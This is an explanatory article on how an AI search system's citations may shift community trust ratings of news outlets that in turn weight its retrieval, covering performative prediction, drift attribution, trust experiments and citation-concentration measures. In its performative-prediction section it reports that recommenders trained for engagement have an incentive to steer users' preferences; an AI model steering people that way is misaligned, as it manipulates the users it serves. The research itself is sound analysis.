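# Detecting drift in source-trust ratings caused by a model's own citations

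## What does it mean for a model to change the ratings it learns from?

AI systems that answer questions from the web usually cite sources, and their designers must decide how the system chooses them. One option is to use source-trust ratings, which measure a group's average trust in a given source, such as a newspaper, a broadcaster or a government website. Suppose a system cites highly rated sources more often, and people come to trust a source partly because they often see it in the system's answers. The ratings then partly reflect the system's own earlier choices. If a rating rises, the source may have improved or the system may have shown it to more people, and we can't tell which from the rating alone. Experiments are needed to determine whether citations do affect trust, but the problem can be stated exactly whatever they find.

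### Who gives the ratings, and how a model uses them

Facebook tried to rank news this way. In January 2018 Mosseri (2018), then head of the company's News Feed, announced that the feed would favor publications "the community rates as trustworthy", based on a survey of a representative sample of its US users. Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in BetaNews, said the company was not comfortable making the judgment itself and doubted that outside experts would solve the problem of objectivity. So the survey asked people whether they knew a source and, if they did, whether they trusted it. Nieman Lab's *Do you recognize the following websites* (2018) noted that the survey was very short and that it was still unclear how much weight the answers would carry.

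Lay readers can judge news sources reasonably well. In *How Fake News Affect Trust in the Output of a Machine Learning* (2020), 82 participants rated individual news stories, and the researchers ranked the outlets by their median rating. A conservative newspaper of record came top, with a median of 6.0 over 256 ratings. The order largely matched rankings by nine media researchers, except that a public-service television source oddly landed between the tabloids and the fake-news sites.

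A designer can put such ratings to work in several ways. In training, the designer can reward a model for answers that cite highly rated sources. More simply, the rating can act as a weight at the moment of retrieval, when the system fetches documents from which to write its answer. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the plainest version:

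score = similarity of the document to the question × reliability of its source

The researchers set their reliability values by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a small test with 120 health documents and ten questions, weighting documents by these values raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. Replacing the hand-set values with a community's trust ratings would produce the kind of system discussed here.

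The third option, a list of preferred sources, is already in wide use. Google tells publishers that a site is more likely to appear as a supporting link in AI Mode and AI Overviews, its AI-written search answers, for users who have marked that site as a favorite. In May 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search* reported that the feature had arrived in AI answers and that users had picked 345,000 different sources. By August, the figure had passed 600,000, according to Loew's *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (2026). The feature is similar to a source-trust rating but isn't one, because it records individual choices rather than averaged scores.

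Ratings are not the only influence on what a model cites, because a model can favor some outlets even without trust weights. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that swapping the outlet names attached to news stories noticeably changed which stories language models selected.

### The loop, step by step

An invented outlet, A, starts the year with a rating of 60 on a 100-point scale. The system divides each source's rating by 100 to get its weight, then multiplies that weight by the article's similarity to the user's question. For one question, A's article has a similarity of 0.80, and an article from a rival rated 65 has a similarity of 0.75. A scores 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.480 and the rival scores 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.488, so the rival gets the citation.

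A also scores highest on many other questions. Each of those answers shows readers A's name and perhaps a link, and some of those readers later take the survey. At the end of the year, A's new rating is 66. On the original question, A now scores 0.528 and the rival still scores 0.488, so the model cites A. More readers see A, and some of them take the next survey. The ratings set the weights that determine which sources the model cites, and some of the people who see those citations then rate the sources again.

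Sources that the model never cites, links or names can drop out of the rating process. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested a rule that slightly adjusted a source type's weight after every query. Over ten queries, the weight for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995, while blogs, user posts and AI-generated text kept their starting weights because none of them reached the top five. The feedback came from the researchers' relevance labels rather than from users, so the result shows only how the rule behaves. A survey reduces the problem because it can ask about sources the model never cites, but respondents can say little about outlets they have never heard of.

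Some reliability scores do not depend on readers' opinions. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability by checking sources against one another. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that raises a source's score when its documents contribute to correct answers, then uses that score in later rankings. This second system also creates a feedback loop, but a source cannot raise its score merely by becoming familiar to the public.

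### Performative prediction

This situation is called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after publication. Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020.

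Their main device is the distribution map, written D(θ): the data that the world produces once a model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed. Here each model brings its own data with it. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error of any available model on the data that it has itself brought about:

θ_PS ∈ argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

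Retraining a model at a stable point on fresh data changes nothing, because the model already fits those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Another model might do much better on the data that it would itself produce, but nobody has collected those data.

In a toy version of the trust loop, a source's weight equals its last rating, and its next rating equals 35 plus half the weight. The *feedback slope*, the number of points the next rating moves when the weight goes up by one point, is then 0.5. From a start of 60, the ratings run 65, 67.5, 68.75 and on towards 70, where they stay. Suppose people rate a second outlet at 70 whatever the model does. Once the first outlet has settled, both have a weight of 70 and a rating of 70 every year, so nobody could tell them apart by collecting more data of the same kind. Changing both weights to 80 would reveal the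 difference, because the first outlet's next rating would be 75 and the second's would still be 70.

The toy loop settles because its slope is below one. If the slope were one or more, the rating would climb until it hit the top of the scale. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem with a similar condition. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best model, and β measures how strongly the error's gradient responds to a change in the data.

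A model's forecasts can settle down, or appear accurate, without being good. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs an event whose probability is 0.01 above any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 below any higher forecast. A forecaster who alternates between 0.5 and a number just above it looks perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time. Yet the forecasts explain none of the variation, and their squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. Always forecasting zero would have reduced the error to 0.01, because the event would then have happened only 1% of the time.

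*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical case. A hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors have the worst forecasts, so they lose the treatment, although their tumors respond to it best. They die sooner without it, which widens the survival gap between the two groups. The model then separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as before, so anyone monitoring its accuracy would conclude that it was succeeding.

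Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to the data as they are, from steering, which changes the data so that the model performs well on them. For source trust, learning means citing outlets that people already trust, while steering means leading people to trust the outlets the model cites. Steering can happen without the designer intending it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that training a recommender for long-run engagement gives it an incentive to shift users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

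It also matters who does the rating. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that learn from a sample, such as an app's existing users, and must then work for a wider population. In their worst case, the sample fulfills the predictions while the population does the opposite. A company that surveys only its own users about sources runs this risk, because the people who answer have been reading its model's citations.

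### Drift from the model and drift from everything else

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the process that generates data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) divides it into performative drift, which a predictive model induces, and intrinsic drift, which has any other cause. For trust ratings, *model-induced drift* is the change in a source's rating that would not have happened if the model had surfaced sources differently. *Intrinsic drift* is all other change in the rating, including any that reflects a real improvement in the source.

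The phrase "would not have happened" makes this a causal claim. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the deployment of a predictive model as an intervention, in the sense that causal inference gives the word, and the standard notation for interventions is that of potential outcomes. Write R₀ for outlet A's rating at the start of the year, R₁(actual) for its rating at the end, after the citations the model really made, and R₁(otherwise) for the rating it would have had at the end if the model had cited differently from the first day of the year. Then:

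R₁(actual) − R₀ = [R₁(actual) − R₁(otherwise)] + [R₁(otherwise) − R₀]

The left side is the observed change, which for A is 66 − 60 = 6 points. The first bracket on the right is model-induced drift and the second is intrinsic drift. The identity always holds, but R₁(otherwise) describes a year that did not happen, so it has to be estimated.

Before that, somebody has to say what "otherwise" means. There are at least three reasonable choices.

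| "Otherwise" | What people would have met instead | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Search engines, social feeds, the outlets themselves | Everything the product did to A's standing, including the reading time it took from other media |
| A model without citations | Similar answers, with no source named or linked | The effect of showing sources at all |
| A model with neutral source order | Cited answers in which trust ratings carry no weight | The effect of feeding the ratings back into the citations |

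An outlet's measured drift depends on the baseline. An outlet with a middling rating might get about as many citations under a neutral order as it gets now, so its model-induced drift against that baseline would be close to zero. Measured against a model that cites no outlets, the same outlet may have gained several points. "Neutral" also needs a definition, because language models have been found to select stories partly by the outlet's name, and removing the trust weights from retrieval leaves that influence in place.

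Carroll and colleagues faced the same choice with recommenders. In simulation, they compared the tastes users developed under a given system with two baselines. One was the users' initial tastes, and the other was the tastes they would have developed under a recommender that picked at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They defined the distance from a baseline as the engagement users got from the chosen items minus the engagement they would have got from the same items with the baseline tastes. Based on their published totals, the distance for a system trained on long-run engagement is about 7.6 from initial tastes and 8.6 from the random-recommender baseline. For a version with a penalty for shifting users, even the sign depends on the baseline, with a distance of −0.9 from initial tastes and +0.7 from the random-recommender baseline.

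### Five explanations for six points

Outlet A's rise from 60 to 66 has several possible causes, and each could account for all of it.

- **Better reporting.** A hired more fact-checkers, made fewer errors, and readers noticed.
- **A news event.** A broke a large story, or a competitor's scandal made A look good by comparison.
- **Different people rating.** Say that A's regular readers give it 70 and everyone else gives it 50. With equal numbers of each in the survey the average is 60. If regular readers make up 80% of the next survey, it is 66, and nobody has changed their mind.
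- **A different use of the scale.** People mark every outlet a tenth higher than they did the year before, perhaps because the survey changed its wording.
- **The model.** It cited A often, and people came to trust a name they kept seeing.

The causes can also overlap. Under Facebook's design, only people who knew a source rated their trust in it. A model that makes A better known therefore changes who rates A, which can move the average even if no one's opinion changes. Or suppose A publishes a good investigation and the model's citations bring it a million readers. The points A gains from those readers count as model-induced because A would not have gained them without the citations, even though A earned them through good reporting.

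An ordinary drift detector cannot show which explanation is right. It compares a recent batch of data with an older one and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance allows. With 1,000 ratings of A in each year and a typical spread of 20 points, the six-point rise is nearly seven standard errors, so the detector would raise an alarm under every explanation on the list. Gower-Winter and colleagues start from the problem that existing detectors cannot distinguish one type of drift from another, and their own "checkerboard" detector gets around it by deliberately altering the predictions. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem in causal terms. Changes in different parts of the process that generates the data can produce similar changes in the data, and when an unmeasured factor affects two quantities, observation alone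 cannot recover the effect of one on the other. A busy election season could be such a factor, if it brings A both more citations and more admirers.

A detector can also miss drift when it matters most. If worse reporting lowered A's rating by four points while the model's citations raised it by four, the rating would not move and the detector would flag nothing. Retraining on newer data, the usual remedy for drift, does not get rid of the problem. Each updated model is likely to cause performative drift of its own, according to *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025).

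### Drift that people would want

Model-induced drift is not in itself an error. A careful regional newspaper may have a low rating because few people have read it. If the model cites it and readers follow the links, find the work sound and rate it higher, the new rating is better informed. Carroll and colleagues similarly accept that people's tastes change in the ordinary course of life, and they do not want a recommender to keep those tastes fixed.

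In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) report a dispute between an "appraisal" view, on which a model's influence can be a good thing, and a "mitigation" view, on which designers should counteract it. They cite Khosrowi, who argues that the appraisal view may let values shape models in ways that make them lose credibility, and that the mitigation view may throw away real benefits. Trust ratings can at least be checked against *audited quality*, a measure of a source's accuracy and standards made without using the community's ratings. Model-induced drift is welcome if it brings a rating closer to audited quality and unwelcome if it moves the rating further away.

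But even welcome drift is a problem for the system that learns from it. Suppose A gained all six points from readers who found it through the model and rightly liked it. An equally careful outlet that the model happened not to cite would still be at 60, and would start the next year with a lower weight than A.

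## Do a model's citations change how people rate the cited source?

A model's citations may plausibly change how people rate the cited sources, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. Surveys and several experiments address related questions, but there appears to be no published randomized experiment in which people see AI answers with different citations and then rate how much they trust the cited outlets. A feedback loop would also require trust to change which outlets the model cites. Researchers have tested that effect, and its strength depends heavily on how the system receives the information about trust.

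### How much of a cited source people see

A citation can directly change someone's opinion only if they see it. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people in its international survey used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% named a chatbot as their main source of news.

These shares limit how far chatbots can move a rating averaged over the whole public. The invented outlet A's rating rose from 60 to 66. If 10% of the raters see the model's citations and nobody else changes their mind, the ratings of that 10% must rise by an average of 60 points to lift the overall average by six, which is impossible on a 100-point scale when they start from 60. But if a company surveys only its own users, and all of them see the citations, their ratings need to rise by an average of only six points. The chatbot figure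 also understates exposure, since many people see AI answers in ordinary search.

Chatbot users also differ from typical raters. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of the youngest age group use chatbots for news weekly, compared with 5% of the oldest. The figure was 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day, and it was above average at both political extremes. Any influence of the model on ratings should appear first in the groups that use chatbots for news most.

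Most people who see a citation do not open it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. Participants clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those pages, and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without an overview, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

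The 1% figure is rough. The browsing dates from March 2025, but the researchers collected the search pages in April. They counted a click when the next address a person visited matched one of the first three cited sources, so they would have missed clicks on sources further down or on sources Google had since replaced.

People say they click through to sources much more often than recorded behavior suggests. In the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries, a third said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers and 28% said they rarely or never did. In the institute's 2026 survey of 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from chatbots. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so the 4% represents more than two in five of those users. The institute warns that faulty memory and a wish to look good can distort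 such answers. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) recorded behavior instead. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, and did so for 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%.

People who read AI answers mostly see an outlet's name and seldom read its work. Some don't even see the name, because on a phone an AI Overview may list no sources until the user taps "Show more". Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, described interviews with twenty users in the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026). Participants said they scanned the citations for names such as CNN or the New York Times as a quick way to judge credibility, often without clicking.

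The sort of drift to expect depends on whether readers open the cited article. Those who do can judge the reporting, while those who see only the outlet's name can become more familiar with it, or credit or blame it for the quality of the answer. At a click rate of 1%, a million AI Overviews would send about 10,000 clicks to all of their cited sources combined. So if citations do raise an outlet's rating, few of the readers who rate it higher will have read its article.

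### What people say an error would do

Being cited could also lower an outlet's rating. In the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters evaluated 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%, such as a claim that the cited source did not support. In one answer to a serious question about Elon Musk, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France segment as fact and linked to a Telegraph video. The Radio France evaluator objected that the chatbot was spreading false information under the broadcaster's name.

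The same report cites a separate BBC survey in which 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, reports that the survey sampled 2,000 people and that 35% agreed the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. If people act on these answers, a model that cites a careful outlet but misreports its stories could lower the outlet's rating even though the outlet's audited quality stayed the same.

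But people were saying how they would react, and no one measured whether their trust actually changed. The question told them about the error, whereas in real life they would have to notice it, and someone who never opens the cited article will miss any mistake that can only be found by checking it. The 42% figure also doesn't show how much less people would trust the outlet, which could be one point or thirty, and there was no comparison group. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an accurate summary, a flawed summary or no summary of the same outlet's story, and then have everyone rate the outlet.

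People are also unreliable judges of what has influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 participants to rate four Amazon products after reading each product's description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or a set of actual reviews, and a third time after reading the other. Ratings shifted towards the AI summary by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale.

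Participants then ranked the information by how helpful it had been. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, although it had influenced them more than the reviews in 27% to 28%. They gave the reviews too much credit relative to the summary in about 28% of cases and made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and information can influence people without helping them, so the rankings are an imperfect test of whether people knew what had influenced them. Higher-ranked information did tend to have influenced people somewhat more. Still, answers to a survey question such as "Have AI citations changed your opinion of this newspaper?" would probably understate the effect.

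### The nearest experiments

Several randomized experiments have tested whether AI output changes people's judgments of news stories, public issues or entertainment. In Hoq, Facciani and Weninger's *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), 1,000 participants each rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw the headlines without an assessment. The others saw either a political-bias label from the news service GroundNews, the same kind of label with left and right reversed, or an assessment by ChatGPT.

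All the labels raised perceived accuracy above the control group's level. The genuine GroundNews labels raised it most, with the ChatGPT labels close behind, which is not quite what the paper's title suggests. The researchers also attached random numbers of likes, shares and comments to the headlines, but these did not significantly change perceived accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that any sign of prominence builds trust.

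Participants gave high ratings to headlines that ChatGPT called accurate and low ratings to those it called inaccurate. Some of that gap may come from the headlines themselves, because ChatGPT's verdicts were not randomly assigned. The larger limitation for source trust is that participants rated headlines, not publishers.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whole search pages. Their 2,004 participants looked at mock results on four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the rest had one that stressed either benefits or harms. The table gives the difference from the pages without a summary, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean a more favorable view.

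| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behavior | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

If outlet ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation is five points. The experiment therefore shows that one short AI text can produce a shift about as large as outlet A's. But we have no reason to expect trust in a newspaper to move as easily as an opinion on a health issue, and a citation contains no argument.

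A model's explicit verdict on an outlet would resemble these summaries more closely than a citation does. Such verdicts may be common, since the Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is. An evaluator who counted only citations would miss their influence.

This research builds on older work on recommender systems. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on what happens when a system displays a predicted rating. In two of them, viewers rated television programs immediately after watching. Their ratings moved towards the number the system had shown them, an effect called *anchoring*. The strength of the effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

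The effect was also linear over the range tested, so each extra point in the displayed rating moved people's own ratings by about the same amount. A constant feedback slope, like the 0.5 in the toy loop, assumes the same kind of response. The comparison is closest for a product that prints each outlet's trust score beside its citation, because a citation alone gives people no number to anchor on. Designers can avoid this particular effect by hiding the scores from anyone who will later take the survey.

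None of these experiments varied how often people saw an outlet's name and then measured their trust in that outlet. *In the brand we trust?*, by Damstra, Lindgren and colleagues, reports a survey experiment in the Netherlands and Sweden in which the type of source affected people's trust in the news it reported. This is evidence that a source's reputation affects trust in its stories, but it does not show that seeing a name repeatedly improves that reputation, which the loop would depend on if few people click.

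### Trust can pass from the outlet to the answer

The evidence that citations make people trust the AI answer itself is much better. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people representative of US adults, and randomly assigned some of them to see answers with reference links. Links increased trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and broken or invented links had as much effect as valid ones.

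In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each reply, which came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants the citations were relevant, and for others the researchers drew them at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants trusted replies with citations more than replies without, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, which differs from Li and Aral's result. But the researchers report that even random citations raised trust, so in both experiments people trusted answers more because of references that could not support them.

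The reputation of the cited outlet also seems to affect trust in the answer. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted its source, around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. One user in Hagar's interviews, who trusted CNN and so could trust an answer that cited it, called this a "transitive property".

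The survey shows only that trust in the source and trust in the answer are correlated. Reeves writes that trust in the source "results in" trust in the answer, and publishers have a commercial interest in that interpretation because they want AI companies to pay for their work. But generally trusting people may trust both the newspaper and the chatbot, and an answer that seems good may improve people's opinion of the source it cites.

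The same ambiguity can make citations appear to change trust ratings when they have no effect. Suppose 1,000 people trust outlet A, 1,000 do not, and citations never change anyone's mind. The model often cites A, so people who trust A like its answers, and 60% of them become regular users, compared with 30% of the people who don't trust A.

| | Trust A | Do not trust A | Share who trust A |
|---|---|---|---|
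| Regular users | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| Everyone else | 400 | 700 | 36% |

Regular users of the model often see outlet A cited, and they are 30 percentage points more likely to trust it than other people are. They chose the model because they already trusted the outlets it cited, but an analyst who compared the two groups could easily conclude that the citations had increased their trust.

The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using a chatbot may build trust in it, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to start using them, and the institute thinks trust plays an important part in that choice.

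### Does trust change what the model cites?

Multiplying trust ratings into the retrieval score builds this effect into the system. Many designers will instead write their preferences into the model's instructions, which can have surprisingly little influence.

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a service that the University of Iceland was preparing before the country's referendum on EU accession talks. The model searched the open web to answer 287 questions. Its instructions included a list of domains to prefer, which an Icelandic fact-checking project had classified as "high confidence". The researchers also ran all the questions without the list.

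The list of preferred sources raised the share of citations that went to listed domains from 12% (of 1,330) to 21% (of 1,183). The public broadcaster RÚV received 50 citations in each run. The list did not contain community trust ratings, but a model would receive a list of the public's favorite outlets in the same form.

A seemingly minor difference in how citations were collected may have mattered more. In an earlier run of the service as configured for launch, it never cited RÚV in 287 answers and drew heavily on Útvarp Saga, a station whose pages the project's expert reviewers often flagged as unfit. The later test used the same model, the same questions and nearly the same instructions, but RÚV appeared regularly and Útvarp Saga rarely. The runs took place a few days apart, and the later one collected citations in a structured format instead of reading them from the answer text. An outlet's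 citations can therefore rise or fall sharply without any change in its trust rating.

Models respond more strongly to stored information about the user. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) reports 3,000 trials with six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five questions about the US midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results. Hagar changed only a short "memory" about the user, like those commercial assistants save from earlier conversations. One control had no memory, and another had an irrelevant memory about a houseplant, which made no detectable difference.

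A memory that the user liked to read a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. For one model, GPT-6 Luna, a right-leaning publisher's chance of appearing there rose from 8% to 58%.

In another memory, the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election. This memory shifted the first three citations to the right by 0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1, equivalent to swapping a left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in roughly one answer out of five. The shift was about as large as that from a memory identifying the user as a Republican. The same memory raised citations of articles containing misinformation or conspiracy claims by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while the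 three OpenAI models never cited any. Because the memory included both the distrust and the election theory, we can't say how much of either change came from distrust alone.

The Icelandic and American results are not directly comparable. In Hagar's study, the preferred publisher was always among the ten search results, so the model only had to choose it, while the Icelandic service first had to find a preferred source on the open web. Stating a preference may work well for choosing among retrieved documents but poorly for guiding the search that retrieves them. A trust weight inside the retrieval system would act earlier and could have a larger effect than the Icelandic list did.

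The strength of the whole loop depends on both effects. If they are roughly linear, the feedback slope is their product:

feedback slope = (change in citation share per point of weight) × (change in rating per point of citation share)

*Citation share* is the percentage of the model's citations that go to one source. If ten extra points of weight raise A's share from 4% to 6%, and each extra percentage point of share raises A's next rating by half a point, the slope is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In the toy loop, where the weight always equals the last rating, a lasting one-point gain from better reporting eventually becomes 1/(1 − slope) points, which is 1.11 points with a slope of 0.1 and 2 points with a slope of 0.5. If citations have no effect on trust, the slope is zero however closely the model follows the ratings. The Icelandic and American tests provide evidence about the first factor, the effect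 of weight on citation share, but no experiment has yet measured the second, the effect of citation share on ratings.

Personal memories make it harder to measure the effect of citations on ratings from ordinary usage data. The community's rating is an average, but an assistant with a memory responds to one person's preferences. If its memory records that a user likes outlet A, the assistant will cite A to that user more often than to other people. That user will also tend to rate A highly, even if no citation has ever changed their opinion of it.

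## Is the model citing fewer sources over time, and does that matter for trust?

The toy loop magnifies lasting differences between outlets' ratings, and the higher-rated outlet then gets a larger share of the citations. A loop like this should make the model's citations more concentrated over time. Anyone can check for this without a survey by asking the model the same questions every week and counting the sources it cites.

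Nobody seems to have published measurements over a long enough period to show whether any AI system's citations have become more concentrated. Most published measurements are snapshots, and Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, calls for studies that follow the same systems over time. The snapshots still show how much citations vary by chance and how easily a change in method can be mistaken for a change in the model.

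### Four measures of concentration

*Citation concentration* is how unequally the model divides its citations among sources. For n sources, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are their shares of the citations, as fractions that add up to 1. Four measures of concentration are in common use.

- The *Gini index* is 0 when all sources have equal shares and approaches 1 when one of many sources has everything. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it equals 2(1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + n·sₙ)/n − (n + 1)/n.
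- The *Herfindahl index* is s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², the probability that two citations picked at random go to the same source. Its inverse is the *effective number of sources*, meaning the number of equally cited sources that would produce the same index.
- *Entropy* is −(s₁ log₂ s₁ + … + sₙ log₂ sₙ), measured in bits. It is high when the source of a random citation is hard to guess, so it falls as concentration rises.
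- The *top-k share* is the combined share of the k most cited sources.

Suppose five sources start the year with 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8% of a model's citations and end it with 55, 20, 10, 9 and 6%. For the start of the year, the sum in the Gini formula is 1 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.40 = 3.77, and the index is 2 × 3.77/5 − 6/5 = 0.31. The Herfindahl index for the same shares is 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.27, which gives an effective number of 3.8 sources.

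The last column of the table shows the start-of-year figures with 20 obscure sources added. Each of these gets 0.1% of the citations, and the original five share the other 98% in the same proportions as before.

| Measure | Start of year | End of year | Start of year plus tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Effective number of sources | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
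| Entropy (bits) | 2.10 | 1.83 | 2.28 |
| Top-3 share | 80% | 85% | 78% |

Every measure shows that concentration rose during the year, but the measures differ in how they respond to the tail, 20 sources that together received only 2% of the citations. Including the tail raised the Gini index from 0.31 to 0.84 and moved the other measures slightly toward lower concentration. The Gini index compares every source with every other, so the 20 sources with almost no citations dominate the comparison. The Herfindahl index squares each source's share, so a source with 0.1% of the citations adds only 0.000001.

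Yang found the same disagreement in real data. The study covers 366,087 citations that 12 OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models gave when answering users between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets, and the concentration figures cover only those. Perplexity had a higher Gini index than Google (0.77 against 0.69), but its 20 most cited outlets received a smaller share of its news citations (28.5% against 31.9%). Yang attributes this to Perplexity's longer tail, since it cited 1,430 news outlets and Google cited 881.

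OpenAI's models had the highest Gini index, 0.83, not far above Perplexity's 0.77. The gap is much larger in the effective number of sources, which was about 12 for OpenAI and at least 80 for each of the other two, based on the shares that Yang lists for the top 20 outlets. Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations, and the Associated Press another 12.2%.

The effective number is the better main figure for tracking a trust loop. The loop matters most for sources that people see often, and websites that appear only once barely affect the effective number.

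### Why published figures don't line up

Two audits also report Gini indexes. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 German-language questions about consumer topics to four AI search engines on about 45 days between January and March. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four engines once each.

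| Study | Questions | Sources counted | Gini index, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Real users' questions on any topic | News outlets | 0.69 (Google), 0.83 (OpenAI) |
| Schulte and colleagues | 32 on consumer topics, repeated daily | All websites | 0.67 (Perplexity), 0.78 (Google AI Mode) |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 712 on politics, health and the environment | All websites | 0.49 (Copilot), 0.65 (ChatGPT) |

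These studies can't support the conclusion that AI citations became less concentrated between 2025 and 2026, although their figures might suggest it when put in order of date. Their rankings of the engines also differ. ChatGPT was the most concentrated of four engines in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, but the third most concentrated of four in Schulte and colleagues' audit.

A model's citations could become more concentrated in a few sources simply because its users ask less about the news and more about what to buy. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI search platforms a balanced set of questions in four categories. On the median platform, the top 20 sources received 30.7% of citations for news questions and 46.8% for product recommendations.

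The list of sources matters too. Yang's index covers only the outlets that a given provider cited at least once. Adding outlets with no citations raises the index according to a simple rule, in which n is the number of cited outlets and N the number on the full list:

new Gini = 1 − (n/N) × (1 − old Gini)

The three providers together cited 1,795 news outlets. Calculating the index over that common list raises Google's from 0.69 to 0.85 and Perplexity's from 0.77 to 0.82, making Google the more concentrated of the two. The change comes entirely from using a different list of outlets, since the citations are the same.

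The Gini index also tends to grow with sample size. For the invented model with five main sources and a tail of 20, a sample of 100 citations would include about two tail sources and give an index of roughly 0.48. A sample of 10,000 would probably include all 20 and give about 0.84. The Herfindahl index would be about 0.26 in both samples. Allaham and Diakopoulos's data may show this effect, because the Gini index was 0.68 when all four engines were pooled, higher than for any engine alone. A company that added a second model to its product and pooled the citations could see a similar rise without either model changing.

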